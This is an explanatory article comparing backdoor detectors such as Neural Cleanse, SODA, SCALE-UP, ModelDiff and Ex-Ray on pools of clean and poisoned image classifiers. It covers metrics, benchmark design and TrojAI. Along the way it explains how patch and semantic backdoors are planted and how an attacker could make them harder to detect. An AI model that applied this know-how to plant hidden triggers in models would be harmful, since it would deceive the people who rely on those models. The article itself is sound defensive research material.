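# Comparing Backdoor Detectors on the Same Models: Neural Cleanse's Successors, ModelDiff, SCALE-UP and SODA

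## What backdoor detectors decide, and why they are compared on the same models

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model gives an output the attacker chose when its input contains a particular pattern or feature, called the trigger, and works normally on all other inputs. A backdoor detector checks whether a trained model has a backdoor, or whether a particular input contains a trigger. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

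Backdoors are dangerous because people often use models they did not train. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who sends a network architecture and a training set to an outside trainer, then accepts the returned weights if the network is accurate enough on images the user kept aside. This check is nearly useless against a backdoor because those images do not contain the trigger, so a poisoned model (one trained with a backdoor) classifies them about as well as a clean model (one trained without).

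### A sticker and a green car

The simplest trigger is a small patch. To plant one in a classifier of handwritten digits, an attacker stamps a white square in the bottom right corner of some training images, changes their labels to "4", and trains the network on the mixture. The network still classifies ordinary digits correctly, but reads any digit with the square as a 4. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses this example. Gu and colleagues did much the same with road signs. Their network classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign, and lost less than 1% of its accuracy on unmarked signs.

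*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) defined a semantic backdoor as one that works on unmodified inputs, so it needs no patch. For example, a classifier might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of green cars labelled as frogs. The attacker changes only the labels of the pictures. Ordinary accuracy barely falls because green cars are rare. Afterwards, any green car triggers the backdoor.

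The standard measure of such an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of backdoor inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Sun and colleagues trained one network to classify the digit 8 on a blue background as a 3. Its accuracy on clean images was 98.2% and its ASR was 98.3%.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a backdoor, and this matters for testing. Wang and colleagues use the word only for behaviour that appears if and only if someone adds a specific trigger to an input. They explicitly exclude plain mislabelling, such as teaching a network that a picture of Obama shows Bill Gates, which they consider a different kind of attack. By that definition, the green cars are arguably not a backdoor.

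"Semantic" also has two uses. The green car belongs to one of the task's classes, car, but the network calls it a frog. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) instead adds pictures that belong to none of the task's classes, such as fruit and vegetables labelled as horses. These pictures are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike anything in the clean training data. Sun and colleagues designed their detector to report a pair of classes, the one that loses images and the one that gains them. In the study by Berta and colleagues, no class loses images, so the detector has no losing class to report.

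### Whole models and single inputs

A model-level detector labels a whole model clean or poisoned. An input-level detector labels a single input as containing a trigger or not, usually while the model is already in service. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares this second kind to a firewall. Someone deciding whether to accept a model needs a verdict on the model itself and has no suspicious inputs to examine yet. TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, concentrated on whole models for a similar reason. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that organisations take models from vendors and public repositories and often cannot see the data used to train them.

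The detectors differ in what they examine and which backdoors they target. Wang and colleagues built Neural Cleanse to find patch triggers in a whole model. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that would make the model assign all other images to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an abnormally small patch. Sun and colleagues built SODA for semantic backdoors. It measures how much hidden neurons contribute to each class, looks for an unusual pattern, and then tries to remove any backdoor it finds. SCALE-UP tests individual inputs. It multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the predicted label stays the same, as it tends to do when the image carries a trigger.

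Unlike the other methods in this comparison, ModelDiff was built to detect copied models, not backdoors (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). If a company suspects that a rival derived a network from its own by fine-tuning, compression or theft, ModelDiff scores how similarly the two networks respond to the same inputs. Li and colleagues mention backdoors as something that copies inherit, so if a published model turns out to have one, it would be useful to find the apps built on it. A tester can use ModelDiff as a backdoor detector only by comparing a suspect model with models known to be clean and treating a large distance as a warning.

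Detectors also differ in what the tester needs. With white-box access, the tester has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output. With black-box access, the tester can only send queries and see the outputs. Some methods also need clean data, and some need reference models, which the tester trains and so knows to be clean or poisoned.

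| Method | Verdict on | Access to the suspect model | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | a model | weights and gradients | correctly labelled clean images |
| SODA | a model | weights and hidden neurons | a small set of clean images |
| SCALE-UP | an input | queries; the predicted label is enough | nothing, or a few clean images per class |
| ModelDiff | a pair of models | queries | a second model for comparison, and normal images of the kind it handles |

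Other methods have different requirements. Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running any inputs through it, and which performs best on smaller models when the tester has a reference set. Reference models can be the most demanding requirement. Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP) trains a second classifier to tell clean networks from poisoned ones, and Berta and colleagues say such methods need a pool of more than 1,000 models, while their own uses fewer than 30.

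### The mystery shopper

The Szeged study considers a consumer protection authority that wants to know whether a company selling model training is honest. The authority places an order as a mystery shopper. It chooses the task, supplies the training images, and knows the full training procedure, including the architecture and settings. When the provider delivers the trained network, the authority must decide whether the provider planted a semantic backdoor, without knowing what kind of picture would trigger it.

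The authority can't simply repeat the training and check that the weights match, because parallel computation and small numerical effects make two runs of the same recipe produce different weights. Berta and colleagues assume that the provider cannot guarantee exact reproduction, or can do so only at a high cost. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor within this variation between runs, so the authority measures the variation first. It trains a small pool of models on machines it trusts, by default 14 clean ones with different random seeds and 14 poisoned ones with backdoors of its own choosing. It then uses the pool to set a threshold for how far a delivered model can lie from the clean ones before it counts as poisoned.

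This authority knows far more than an ordinary buyer. The approach cannot work for a service built on the provider's private data, because the authority cannot train the pool without that data. Berta and colleagues estimate that the approach takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model, though the authority can reuse the thresholds as long as the task stays secret. They also concede that a provider who skimped on the agreed training, say by running fewer epochs (passes through the data), could set off the alarm with no backdoor present. A provider who recognises the shopper can deliver a clean model.

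The pool is also useful for comparing detectors, because the tester knows which of its models have backdoors and can run any detector on them. Berta and colleagues tried seven earlier methods on such pools, including ModelDiff, SCALE-UP, SODA and ULP, but they did not run every method on every pool.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

On a model pool a detector can make two kinds of mistake. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned models that it flags, so missed backdoors lower it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models that it flags wrongly, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of clean models that it correctly passes, or $1 - FPR$. Youden's J combines them:

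$$J = TPR + TNR - 1 = TPR - FPR$$

A perfect detector scores 1 and a guessing one scores 0. A detector that got every verdict wrong would score −1.

Suppose a detector flags 12 of 14 poisoned models and 2 of 14 clean ones. Its TPR is 12/14, or about 0.86. Its TNR is also 12/14, because it passed 12 of the clean models. J is therefore 12/14 + 12/14 − 1, or about 0.71. One more correct verdict, on either kind of model, would add 1/14, or about 0.07. A detector that scores 0.79 on this pool therefore judged only one more model correctly than one that scores 0.71.

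On a balanced pool, plain accuracy equals $(J+1)/2$; here that is 24 correct verdicts out of 28, or 86%. This equation does not generally hold when the pool is unbalanced. With 90 clean models and 10 poisoned ones, a detector that called every model clean would be 90% accurate, but it would miss all 10 poisoned models and have a J of 0.

J doesn't show which kind of mistake a detector makes. A detector that flags 10 of the 14 poisoned models and no clean ones scores 0.71, and so does one that flags all 14 poisoned models and 4 clean ones. An authority that has to accuse a company in public is unlikely to consider these two detectors equally good. Berta and colleagues chose J because it weighs the two error rates equally, and they note that an authority with other preferences could calibrate its threshold on a different measure.

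ASR is not in the formula because it describes the poisoned model, not the detector, but it determines whether the count is meaningful. If backdoor inputs reach the attacker's class no more often than chance, the detector has little to find, and it would be unfair to record a miss when it flags nothing.

### Why published scores do not line up

The four detectors can't be ranked from the results in their own papers, because those results are in different units and can't be converted into one another. Li and colleagues report that ModelDiff was correct on 91.7% of 144 pairs of models, where being correct means giving a higher similarity score to a pair in which one model derives from the other. For SCALE-UP, Guo and colleagues report AUROC, which is measured over images and needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a trigger gets a higher score than a randomly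 chosen clean one. Sun and colleagues tested SODA on 21 networks trained on 6 datasets, with two kinds of semantic backdoor for each dataset.

A shared unit would not be enough either, because a detector's score depends heavily on the attack. Guo and colleagues also ran an older input-level detector, STRIP, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its AUROC was 0.989 against the BadNets patch but 0.475, slightly worse than chance, against WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image. Someone who tested STRIP only on patches could have honestly reported a nearly perfect score.

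The papers also assume different attackers. Sun and colleagues consider an attacker who can change some training labels but has no direct access to the model, whereas the Szeged provider runs the entire training. Wang and colleagues assume that most of a model's classes carry no backdoor, which is reasonable if the attacker wants to stay hidden, but an attacker could choose otherwise.

TrojAI made good progress on this problem. Its test teams built successive rounds of clean and poisoned models, and a public leaderboard let outside researchers submit detectors to the same tests. But Berta and colleagues point out that most of the poisoned models contain patch backdoors and none contains a semantic backdoor. A high rank on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find a semantic backdoor, such as one triggered by green cars. Reese and colleagues also found that techniques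 that work on one type of AI, such as image recognition, often fail on another, such as language processing.

Running every detector on one pool keeps the models, the backdoors and the unit of scoring the same, but the detectors still differ in what the tester has to know. Neural Cleanse needs no reference models, while ModelDiff cannot detect backdoors without them, so if ModelDiff performs better, the reference models may be part of the reason. SCALE-UP is at a disadvantage because it scores individual inputs, and the tester must find a way to combine scores over many inputs before using them to classify a model.

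## Building the pool of clean and poisoned models

Comparing detectors requires models known to be clean or poisoned, and the simplest way to get them is to train them. Berta and colleagues trained theirs on two image tasks, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Imagenette consists of ten classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Each pool has 14 clean and 14 poisoned networks, and in the main pools all of them are ResNet-18s, a small and very common image classifier. The clean networks in a pool differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images.

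### Planting the backdoors

To poison a CIFAR-10 network, Berta and colleagues pick one of the ten classes at random, for example horse. They then pick a group of pictures from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes sorted into 20 superclasses, such as fruit and vegetables. Every picture in that superclass joins the training set with the label "horse", and training goes ahead as usual. For Imagenette, the extra pictures come from a single random ImageNet class. In symbols, the clean dataset $D$ becomes

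$$D_p = D \cup B$$

where every picture in $B$ carries the attacked label $t$. Nothing in $D$ changes, so the network still sees all the correctly labelled horses.

Berta and colleagues choose the extra pictures only partly at random, excluding the OOD class that activates the attacked class most strongly in a clean model. They do this because even a clean network assigns some unfamiliar pictures to the attacked class. For instance, CIFAR-100 has a superclass that includes buses and pickup trucks, and a clean CIFAR-10 network would probably classify many of them as trucks. If these pictures were the backdoor for the truck class, the "poisoned" network would behave much like a clean one. The exclusion keeps the labels "clean" and "poisoned" meaningful, but it also removes what is probably the hardest backdoor to detect. A provider who cared more about hiding the backdoor than about control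 might choose that class.

Most of the poisoned networks have a single attacked class, because Berta and colleagues expected this to change the network least. They also built CIFAR-10 pools in which all ten classes are attacked, each with its own OOD class. Other pools use different architectures and tasks. The face-recognition pool is the closest to a practical attack. Its networks learn to tell apart 100 people from the VGGFace2 dataset, and the backdoor is another person, whom the poisoned networks identify as one of the 100.

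### Three ways of training

For each of the two main tasks there are three pools, one with standard training and two with adversarial training. That makes six pools and 168 networks. Standard training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst slightly altered version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \max_{\|x-\hat{x}\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f(\hat{x},\theta),y)$$

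Here $f$ is the network's output, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single colour value. The training code approximates the inner maximum by projected gradient descent (PGD). It shifts each colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any value that has moved further than $\epsilon$ back to that limit, and repeats. The weaker setting uses an $\epsilon$ of 4 on the usual 0 to 255 scale and takes 3 steps, while the stronger one uses an $\epsilon$ of 8 and takes 10 steps. The authority can ask for adversarial training if it makes backdoors easier to find.

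Besides the adversarial training itself, the adversarially trained Imagenette networks differ from the standard ones mainly in their larger batch size. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks also learn from a million images generated by a diffusion model, which fill 70% of every batch, and they train for the equivalent of 400 epochs, compared with at most 100 for standard training. Imagenette therefore gives the cleaner comparison, because if a detector does better on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, robustness to small changes may not be the reason.

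### Checking that the backdoors work

Berta and colleagues checked that each group of networks behaved as its label implied, because training on poisoned images doesn't guarantee that a network learns the backdoor. In the standard pools, average accuracy was 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on Imagenette, and the average attack success rate (ASR) was 0.90 on both. Poisoned and clean networks were equally accurate on ordinary images.

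The clean networks were also tested on the same backdoor pictures. They assigned about one in ten to the attacker's target class, which is chance level for these tasks. Without this check, a high attack success rate (ASR) could mean that any network would classify fruit as a horse.

Some backdoors work less reliably. In a pool of vision transformers (ViT), a newer architecture than ResNet, the average ASR was 0.78, with an accuracy of 0.82. Berta and colleagues trained networks that were also meant to disguise their backdoors. Some of these attacks hardly worked, so for part of the analysis they kept only those with an ASR of at least 0.25. This cut-off is lenient, since an attack can meet it while failing on three quarters of the backdoor pictures. They repeated the analysis with a cut-off of 0.5.

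The most revealing check tested networks on OOD pictures that were not part of their backdoors. Clean networks assigned many of these pictures to some classes and few to others. In many poisoned networks, the attacked class acted "almost like an OOD-detector class", and the network assigned unfamiliar pictures in general to it. A network trained to classify fruit as a horse may therefore classify many other unfamiliar pictures as horses too.

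This makes the backdoors easier to find than their description suggests, because a tester who never thought of fruit could notice the effect with other pictures. A more careful attacker might be able to prevent this by adding other OOD pictures with scattered labels, so that the network had to single out the fruit. Reese and colleagues explain that the TrojAI test teams took a similar precaution with patches. The teams also put triggers on images from classes that were not under attack and kept the correct labels, which forced the network to tie the trigger to the intended class. Berta and colleagues describe no such step, so their pools may not show how well detectors would find a narrower backdoor.

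### How many models, and what they cost

Fourteen networks of each kind looks like a small number, so Berta and colleagues tested whether more would help. They enlarged the Imagenette pool with the weaker adversarial training to 50 clean and 50 poisoned networks and set aside 10 of each as a fixed test set. From the other 80 they drew 500 random pools of each size, from 2 clean and 2 poisoned networks up to 40 of each. They used each pool to set a threshold and averaged Youden's J on the 20 held-out networks. For the best settings, adding networks beyond the smallest pool sizes brought no significant gain.

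This is decent evidence that a small pool is enough to calibrate their own method on that task. It is weaker than 500 repetitions might suggest, because all the pools come from the same 80 networks and overlap heavily at the larger sizes, and at 40 + 40 only one pool is possible. The average also doesn't show how badly an unlucky pool might do, which matters because a real authority would have only one pool. In a harder test that included disguised backdoors, moving from 28 to 180 calibration models raised the best J only from 0.68 to 0.72.

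Ranking detectors requires more models than calibrating a single detector. With a pool of 28 models, many of the differences between detectors that a tester would like to measure are no larger than the effect of changing the verdict on one model.

Simple arithmetic reproduces the hundredfold increase in computation that Berta and colleagues estimate. Training 28 networks takes 28 times as much computation as training one. With 3 PGD steps, each batch needs about four passes where standard training needs one, so the total is about 28 × 4 = 112 times as much. With 10 steps, each batch needs about eleven passes and the total rises to roughly 300 times, even before counting the longer training on CIFAR-10.

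### Two larger designs

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad benchmark of more than 6,000 poisoned and 700 clean networks, covering 14 architectures and 21 attacks. Yu and colleagues built it for their own detector, HTell, which feeds random values straight into a network's last layers and checks whether one class gets a suspicious share of the predictions. The tasks are handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The attacks include patches, faint patterns blended into the whole image, warps, and direct edits to a finished network's weights. Yu and colleagues list no semantic backdoors.

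The main test has far fewer clean networks (426) than poisoned ones (4,850). For CIFAR-10, there are 147 clean networks across seven architectures, or 21 for each, so one false alarm changes an architecture's false positive rate by almost 5 percentage points. The benchmark can show in detail which attacks a detector misses, but it gives a much rougher estimate of how often the detector flags a clean model.

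The pool was also too large for some of the competing detectors. Neural Cleanse needed more than 24 hours for a single vision transformer trained on TinyImageNet. BARBIE, a recent detector that runs a separate optimisation for every class, averaged about 6,100 seconds per network. At that rate, the main test would take roughly a year if the networks ran one after another. The slowest detector effectively limits the size of a shared pool, so Yu and colleagues compared the detectors on a random subset of 1,350 poisoned and 232 clean networks.

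TrojAI prioritised keeping the test models out of the participants' hands. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models over the whole programme, about half of them poisoned. The test teams split the models in each detection round into a public training set, a withheld test set and usually a second withheld set to catch detectors that had adapted too closely to the first. In the opening round, these sets had 1,000, 100 and 100 models. Participants submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the US standards institute NIST ran on machines without a network connection.

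Reese and colleagues decided not to release the test models, though doing so would have been much less work. Participants could have inspected released models by hand, and the programme's goal was to develop automatic detectors. Later rounds also had fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one poisoned, to discourage methods that depended on hundreds of labelled examples.

The early TrojAI images were artificial. They showed a traffic sign pasted onto a street scene, and the trigger was a coloured polygon. Over time the teams added triggers that worked only in one position or one colour, and triggers that changed the colours of the whole picture like a photo filter. Some networks had as many as four triggers.

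| | Szeged pools | HTell benchmark | TrojAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 14 clean and 14 poisoned per pool | over 700 clean, over 6,000 poisoned | 19,264 models, about half poisoned |
| Backdoors | natural OOD pictures | 21 attacks, mostly added patterns | mostly added patterns, some with conditions |
| Differences among clean models | random seed only, within a pool | seed, architecture and task | architecture, data and training settings, depending on the round |
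| Who runs the detectors | the pool's builders | the pool's builders | NIST, on withheld models |

### Differences other than the backdoor

A detector may pick up differences between clean and poisoned models that are unrelated to hidden behaviour. In the Szeged pools, the most obvious candidate is the number of training images. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000, and a CIFAR-100 superclass adds about 2,500 to the attacked class, raising its share of the training data from 10% to about 14%. Networks trained on unbalanced data tend to favour the larger class even when every label is correct. Berta and colleagues report no control in which clean networks received the same number of harmless extra images.

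Patch attacks often create a larger imbalance, because the attacker moves images from other classes into the target class. Arazzi and Nocera (2026) point out in *LoRA as Oracle* that poisoning 20% of a dataset can leave the target class with about 28% of the images. Anyone who had the training data could then identify the target by counting labels. By the same calculation, the 10% poisoning rate that Yu and colleagues normally used gives the target class 19% of CIFAR-10. A tester who has only the finished network can't count labels, but the imbalance could still bias the network's answers towards one class, and HTell tests for this bias.

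In the pools with ten attacked classes, every class gains extra pictures, so the imbalance largely disappears. The Szeged method still separated clean from poisoned networks perfectly with most of its settings, which means imbalance can't fully explain its results. But these poisoned networks have ten backdoors each and were trained on about 50% more images than the clean ones, so they are poor evidence about what makes a single backdoor detectable.

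Two extra groups of clean networks would test this better. One group could train on 2,500 additional pictures of real horses, to match the image count. The other could train on the fruit pictures with their labels spread evenly over all ten classes, which adds unfamiliar content without creating a target class for an attacker. A detector that flags either group is responding to something other than a backdoor. With 14 networks in each group, these controls would double the compute needed to build the pool.

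Accuracy is another unintended cue. A badly trained network that regularly confuses two classes looks a lot like one with a backdoor between them, and Reese and colleagues say that such errors caused false positives throughout TrojAI. The test teams responded by requiring minimum accuracies. They also tried to make the networks reasonably robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool an already trained network. An adversarial patch can affect a clean network in the same way that a planted trigger affects a poisoned one.

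### Classifiers that read only the weights

Weight analysis offers a simple way to find out whether a pool contains cues of this kind. Reese and colleagues describe a version that uses logistic regression, one of the plainest classifiers available. It lines up all the weights of a network in one long vector $\mathcal{T}$ and estimates the probability that the network is poisoned as

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(W^{\top}\mathcal{T}+b)}}$$

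where $W$ and $b$ come from training on networks with known labels. There are far too many weights to use them all, so the method first keeps the 25 blocks of weights that best separate the two groups, and then the 1,000 most useful individual weights within them. In some versions it also subtracts the weights of a reference model.

This worked very well on several TrojAI rounds. The AUC (AUROC, measured here over models instead of images) reached 0.99 on the image-classification round of September 2022. But it was only 0.51 to 0.56, barely better than chance, on the object-detection round of February 2023, where the best other method reached 0.93.

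Part of the explanation is how the test teams made the models. In many later rounds they fine-tuned a published network, which means they trained it a little further. The weights stay close to the published ones, so any tampering stands out as an odd difference. Reese and colleagues say that this made detection significantly easier for methods that analyse weights, and that the teams trained from scratch whenever they could.

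In its basic form, the method does much worse on networks that start from random weights. On models from a 2022 public competition, its AUC was 0.54 for digit classifiers and 0.44 for traffic-sign classifiers. One reason is that two networks can compute the same thing with their hidden neurons in different orders, so comparing weights at the same position in each network means little. Sorting the values within each block removes this problem and raised the AUCs to 0.87 and 0.90.

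So poisoned networks can differ measurably from clean ones even when they share no starting point, but the classifier may not have detected the backdoor itself. In a further experiment with 400 small networks trained on pictures of clothing, the classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.99 even when it was trained on one trigger and tested on another. It had learned something more general than a single trigger, but this could be a side effect of the poisoning procedure, such as a larger target class.

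The trace may lie in the final layer's weights. Another TrojAI team found that in networks with a trigger that works on every class, the final-layer weights leading to the target class tend to have an unusually large sum. The team attributes this to the target class having to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others. But a class given 2,500 varied, harmless extra images would also have to accept a wider range, which is a good reason to include controls with extra images.

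In the clothing experiment, 20 training models were enough for an AUC above 0.95, so a tester could try this classifier even on pools as small as Szeged's. A near-perfect score would be a reason to check for a training difference other than the poisoning before concluding that more sophisticated detectors find backdoors.

### Clean models with natural backdoors

A clean network can learn a shortcut that works like a backdoor even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that was trained on images of cows only on grass and comes to rely on the grass. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it. A detector that finds it has found a real weakness, but this counts as a false positive because the network is labeled clean in the pool.

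To estimate how common this is, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory counted the clean TrojAI models that no more than half of the teams' best detectors classified correctly. Across the first twelve rounds, they found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share ranged from 1% to 14% depending on the round.

The researchers then tested whether these models had anything in common. For each training setting, they compared the suspicious models with thousands of random groups of the same size. In the fourth round, the only setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training, which tended to be higher for the suspicious models. In the fifth round, which used text, half of the suspicious models had been trained on the same dataset, a collection of grocery reviews, out of eleven available.

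These models are only candidates. The detectors may share a flaw, and Reese and colleagues say that confirming actual weaknesses would take further analysis. Still, the link with adversarial training matters for the Szeged pools, where two of the three training regimes use it. Berta and colleagues found that adversarial training helped their method, but it may make other detectors less effective. Excluding the OOD class nearest to a natural backdoor doesn't remove the problem, because that step only affects which backdoor goes into the poisoned networks and leaves any shortcuts in the clean ones.

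A pool whose clean models are too similar can also make false alarms look rarer than they are. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, BARBIE wrongly flagged 59% of the clean networks. They suggest this may be because their clean models, trained from scratch with different seeds, were varied, but they did not test this explanation separately. The clean networks in a Szeged pool also have different seeds, but they share one architecture, one dataset and one recipe. That is the right amount of variety for a mystery shopper who dictates all three. Someone checking a model downloaded from a stranger would need clean models with different data, training lengths and settings, because an unfamiliar recipe could otherwise look like a backdoor.

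## Running Neural Cleanse and the detectors that followed it

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor by comparing how much an image must change for the network to assign it to each class. Wang and colleagues think of a backdoor as a shortcut to one class. Making a network mistake a dog for a horse normally takes a large change to the picture. If a white square is the trigger for the horse class, adding the square is enough, and it works equally well on pictures of ships and frogs. The backdoored class should therefore require the smallest change.

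### Searching for the smallest trigger

The search treats one class at a time, $t$, as the possible target. It looks for a pattern $\Delta$, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Together they change an image $x$ into

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ its colour channel. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel, 0 leaves it alone, and anything in between blends the two. Real patches use only 0 and 1, but the continuous range lets gradient descent adjust the mask a little at a time.

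Writing $A(x,m,\Delta)$ for the changed image, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \quad \text{for } x \in X$$

over a set $X$ of clean images. The loss $\ell$ falls as more of the changed images land in class $t$. The size of the mask, $|m|$, is the sum of its values, so the second term favours small triggers. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the finished trigger sends more than 99% of the images to $t$. One mask and one pattern must work for all the images, whereas an ordinary adversarial example only has to fool the network on a single picture.

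### Finding the odd class out

After searching every class, the tester has a list of mask sizes. Suppose a network with ten classes gives 62, 58, 71, 65, 60, 68, 64, 59, 66 and 20. The median is 63. The distances from the median are 1, 5, 8, 2, 3, 5, 1, 4, 3 and 43, and the median of those distances is 3.5. This is the median absolute deviation (MAD). Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, and gives 5.19. The last class then has an anomaly index of

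$$\frac{|20-63|}{1.4826 \times 3.5} \approx 8.3$$

which is far above the usual cutoff of 2, so Neural Cleanse flags the network and names the last class as the target. The class with the largest mask, 71, has an index of only 1.5, and it would not count anyway because only small masks are suspicious.

If the score used the mean and standard deviation instead of the median, the small mask would inflate the spread it is measured against, and the same class would score only 2.7. The median doesn't help if most classes have backdoors, because small masks are then normal for that network.

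Wang and colleagues tried the method on six infected networks and their six clean counterparts. They poisoned four of the infected networks themselves, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition networks released by the inventors of a different attack, with triggers covering 7% of the image. All the infected networks had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2.

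In the four networks with white squares, the search recovered something close to the real trigger. In the handwritten-digit network, the square covered 16 pixels and the recovered mask had a size of 12. In the other two networks, the recovered mask was much smaller than the trigger (311 against 3,481 in one case) and lay in a different part of the image. A recovered trigger is therefore evidence of a shortcut, but not necessarily the attacker's pattern.

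Neural Cleanse was less reliable at identifying individual infected classes. In an infected network that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the right class along with 23 others. If the mask sizes were normally distributed, about 29 of the 1,283 would fall below the cutoff by chance. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation, since no class in the clean version fell below the cutoff. Still, under the same assumption, a clean network with only ten classes would be wrongly flagged about one time in five.

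Later results are closer to this estimate than to the perfect score on six clean networks. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) report in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* that Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged clean CIFAR-10 networks in 28% of trials.

### Too many classes to search

On the network with 1,283 classes, each search took 14.6 seconds and the whole run took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues say a full run on the larger face networks could take up to 17 days. To save time, they stopped all the searches early, once the ranking of the classes had settled, and finished the searches only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones for comparison. This took 1.3 hours and still found the infected class.

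An attacker can make the search harder by restricting the trigger to one source class, so that the square makes the model label dogs as horses but doesn't change how it labels ships. Neural Cleanse can miss this because it looks for a trigger that works on images from every other class. The tester then has to search each ordered pair of classes, which means 90 searches for 10 classes and 9,900 for 100.

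K-Arm, published in 2021, gives each of these candidates a little optimisation, then gives the promising ones more. *DISTIL*, by Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, explains that this approach borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to decide which of several slot machines to keep playing. K-Arm divides computing time differently but uses the same evidence as before. As Berta and colleagues describe it, K-Arm reports a backdoor when it finds a trigger smaller than a set threshold, so it still relies on the attacker's trigger being small.

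### Small triggers in clean networks

The natural shortcuts that clean networks learn can also show up as small triggers. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, shows a trigger that ABS, an older inversion detector, found for the deer class of a clean CIFAR-10 network. The trigger looks like antlers, but a detector that judges only by size could mistake it for a backdoor.

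Their method, Ex-Ray, takes a trigger that another detector has found and tests whether it consists of natural features. It works inside the network, on feature maps, which are grids of activations that respond to particular visual features. Let $g$ be the part of the network up to a chosen layer and $h$ the rest. For an image $x_v$ from the victim class $V$ and an image $x_t$ from the target class $T$, Ex-Ray looks for the smallest mask $M$ over the feature maps such that

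$$h\big(g(x_v)\cdot M + g(x_t)\cdot(1-M)\big)=V$$
$$h\big(g(x_v)\cdot(1-M) + g(x_t)\cdot M\big)=T$$

Swapping the feature maps marked by the mask $M$ between the two images also swaps their labels. In practice, the values of $M$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and Ex-Ray fits one mask to a set of image pairs.

It does this twice. One mask, $M_1$, marks what separates ordinary victim images from ordinary target images. The other, $M_2$, marks what separates victim images from the same images with the trigger added. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

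$$\textstyle\sum \min(M_1,M_2) > 0.8 \times \min\big(\sum M_1,\ \sum M_2\big)$$

For example, let $M_1$ be (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0.1) over four feature maps. If $M_2$ is (0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0), the overlap of 1.5 exceeds the threshold of 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28, so Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. If $M_2$ is (0.1, 0, 0.9, 0.6), the threshold is the same but the overlap is only 0.2, so Ex-Ray treats the trigger as planted. Because the masks can vary from run to run, Ex-Ray also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask works in place of the other on more than 80% of the images.

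Liu and colleagues tested Ex-Ray on 4,246 networks, about half of them poisoned. For attacks with large or variable triggers, such as reflections across the whole image, they report accuracy of 80% to 88%, compared with 50% to 70% for earlier detectors. The main benefit is fewer false alarms. On TrojAI's second round, with polygon triggers, ABS alone flagged 254 of 276 poisoned networks and 218 of 552 clean ones. Adding Ex-Ray reduced this to 198 poisoned networks and 19 clean ones, which raised Youden's J from about 0.53 to 0.68. The improvement is partly due to the test design. Liu and colleagues gave ABS a generous size limit so that it would miss few backdoors, which produced many false alarms for Ex-Ray to remove.

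Ex-Ray only discards triggers, so it can't recover one that the first detector missed. It also has trouble when the attacker builds a trigger from the target class's own features. When Liu and colleagues used a large piece of a dog picture as a trigger for the dog class, Ex-Ray detected only half of the poisoned networks. That attack is barely a backdoor, though, since the same piece also made clean networks classify 70% of images as dogs.

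DFTND looks for a different sign of a shortcut. Berta and colleagues explain that it compares the change that fools the network on one image with a universal change that fools it on many. In a clean network, the easiest way to get a particular image of a dog classified as a horse is unlikely to work on an image of a ship. In a network with a patch backdoor, both changes may resemble the patch. The trigger doesn't have to be small for DFTND to work, but the same shortcut must work across images.

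### Triggers that are not patches

A mask and a pattern describe a sticker well but are poorly suited to an attack that warps the whole image. FeatureRE therefore searches in feature space. It trains a small network to alter the image and uses a mask over internal activations to constrain the effect. The tester no longer has to guess what the trigger looks like in pixels, but the method still depends on the altered images sharing some features.

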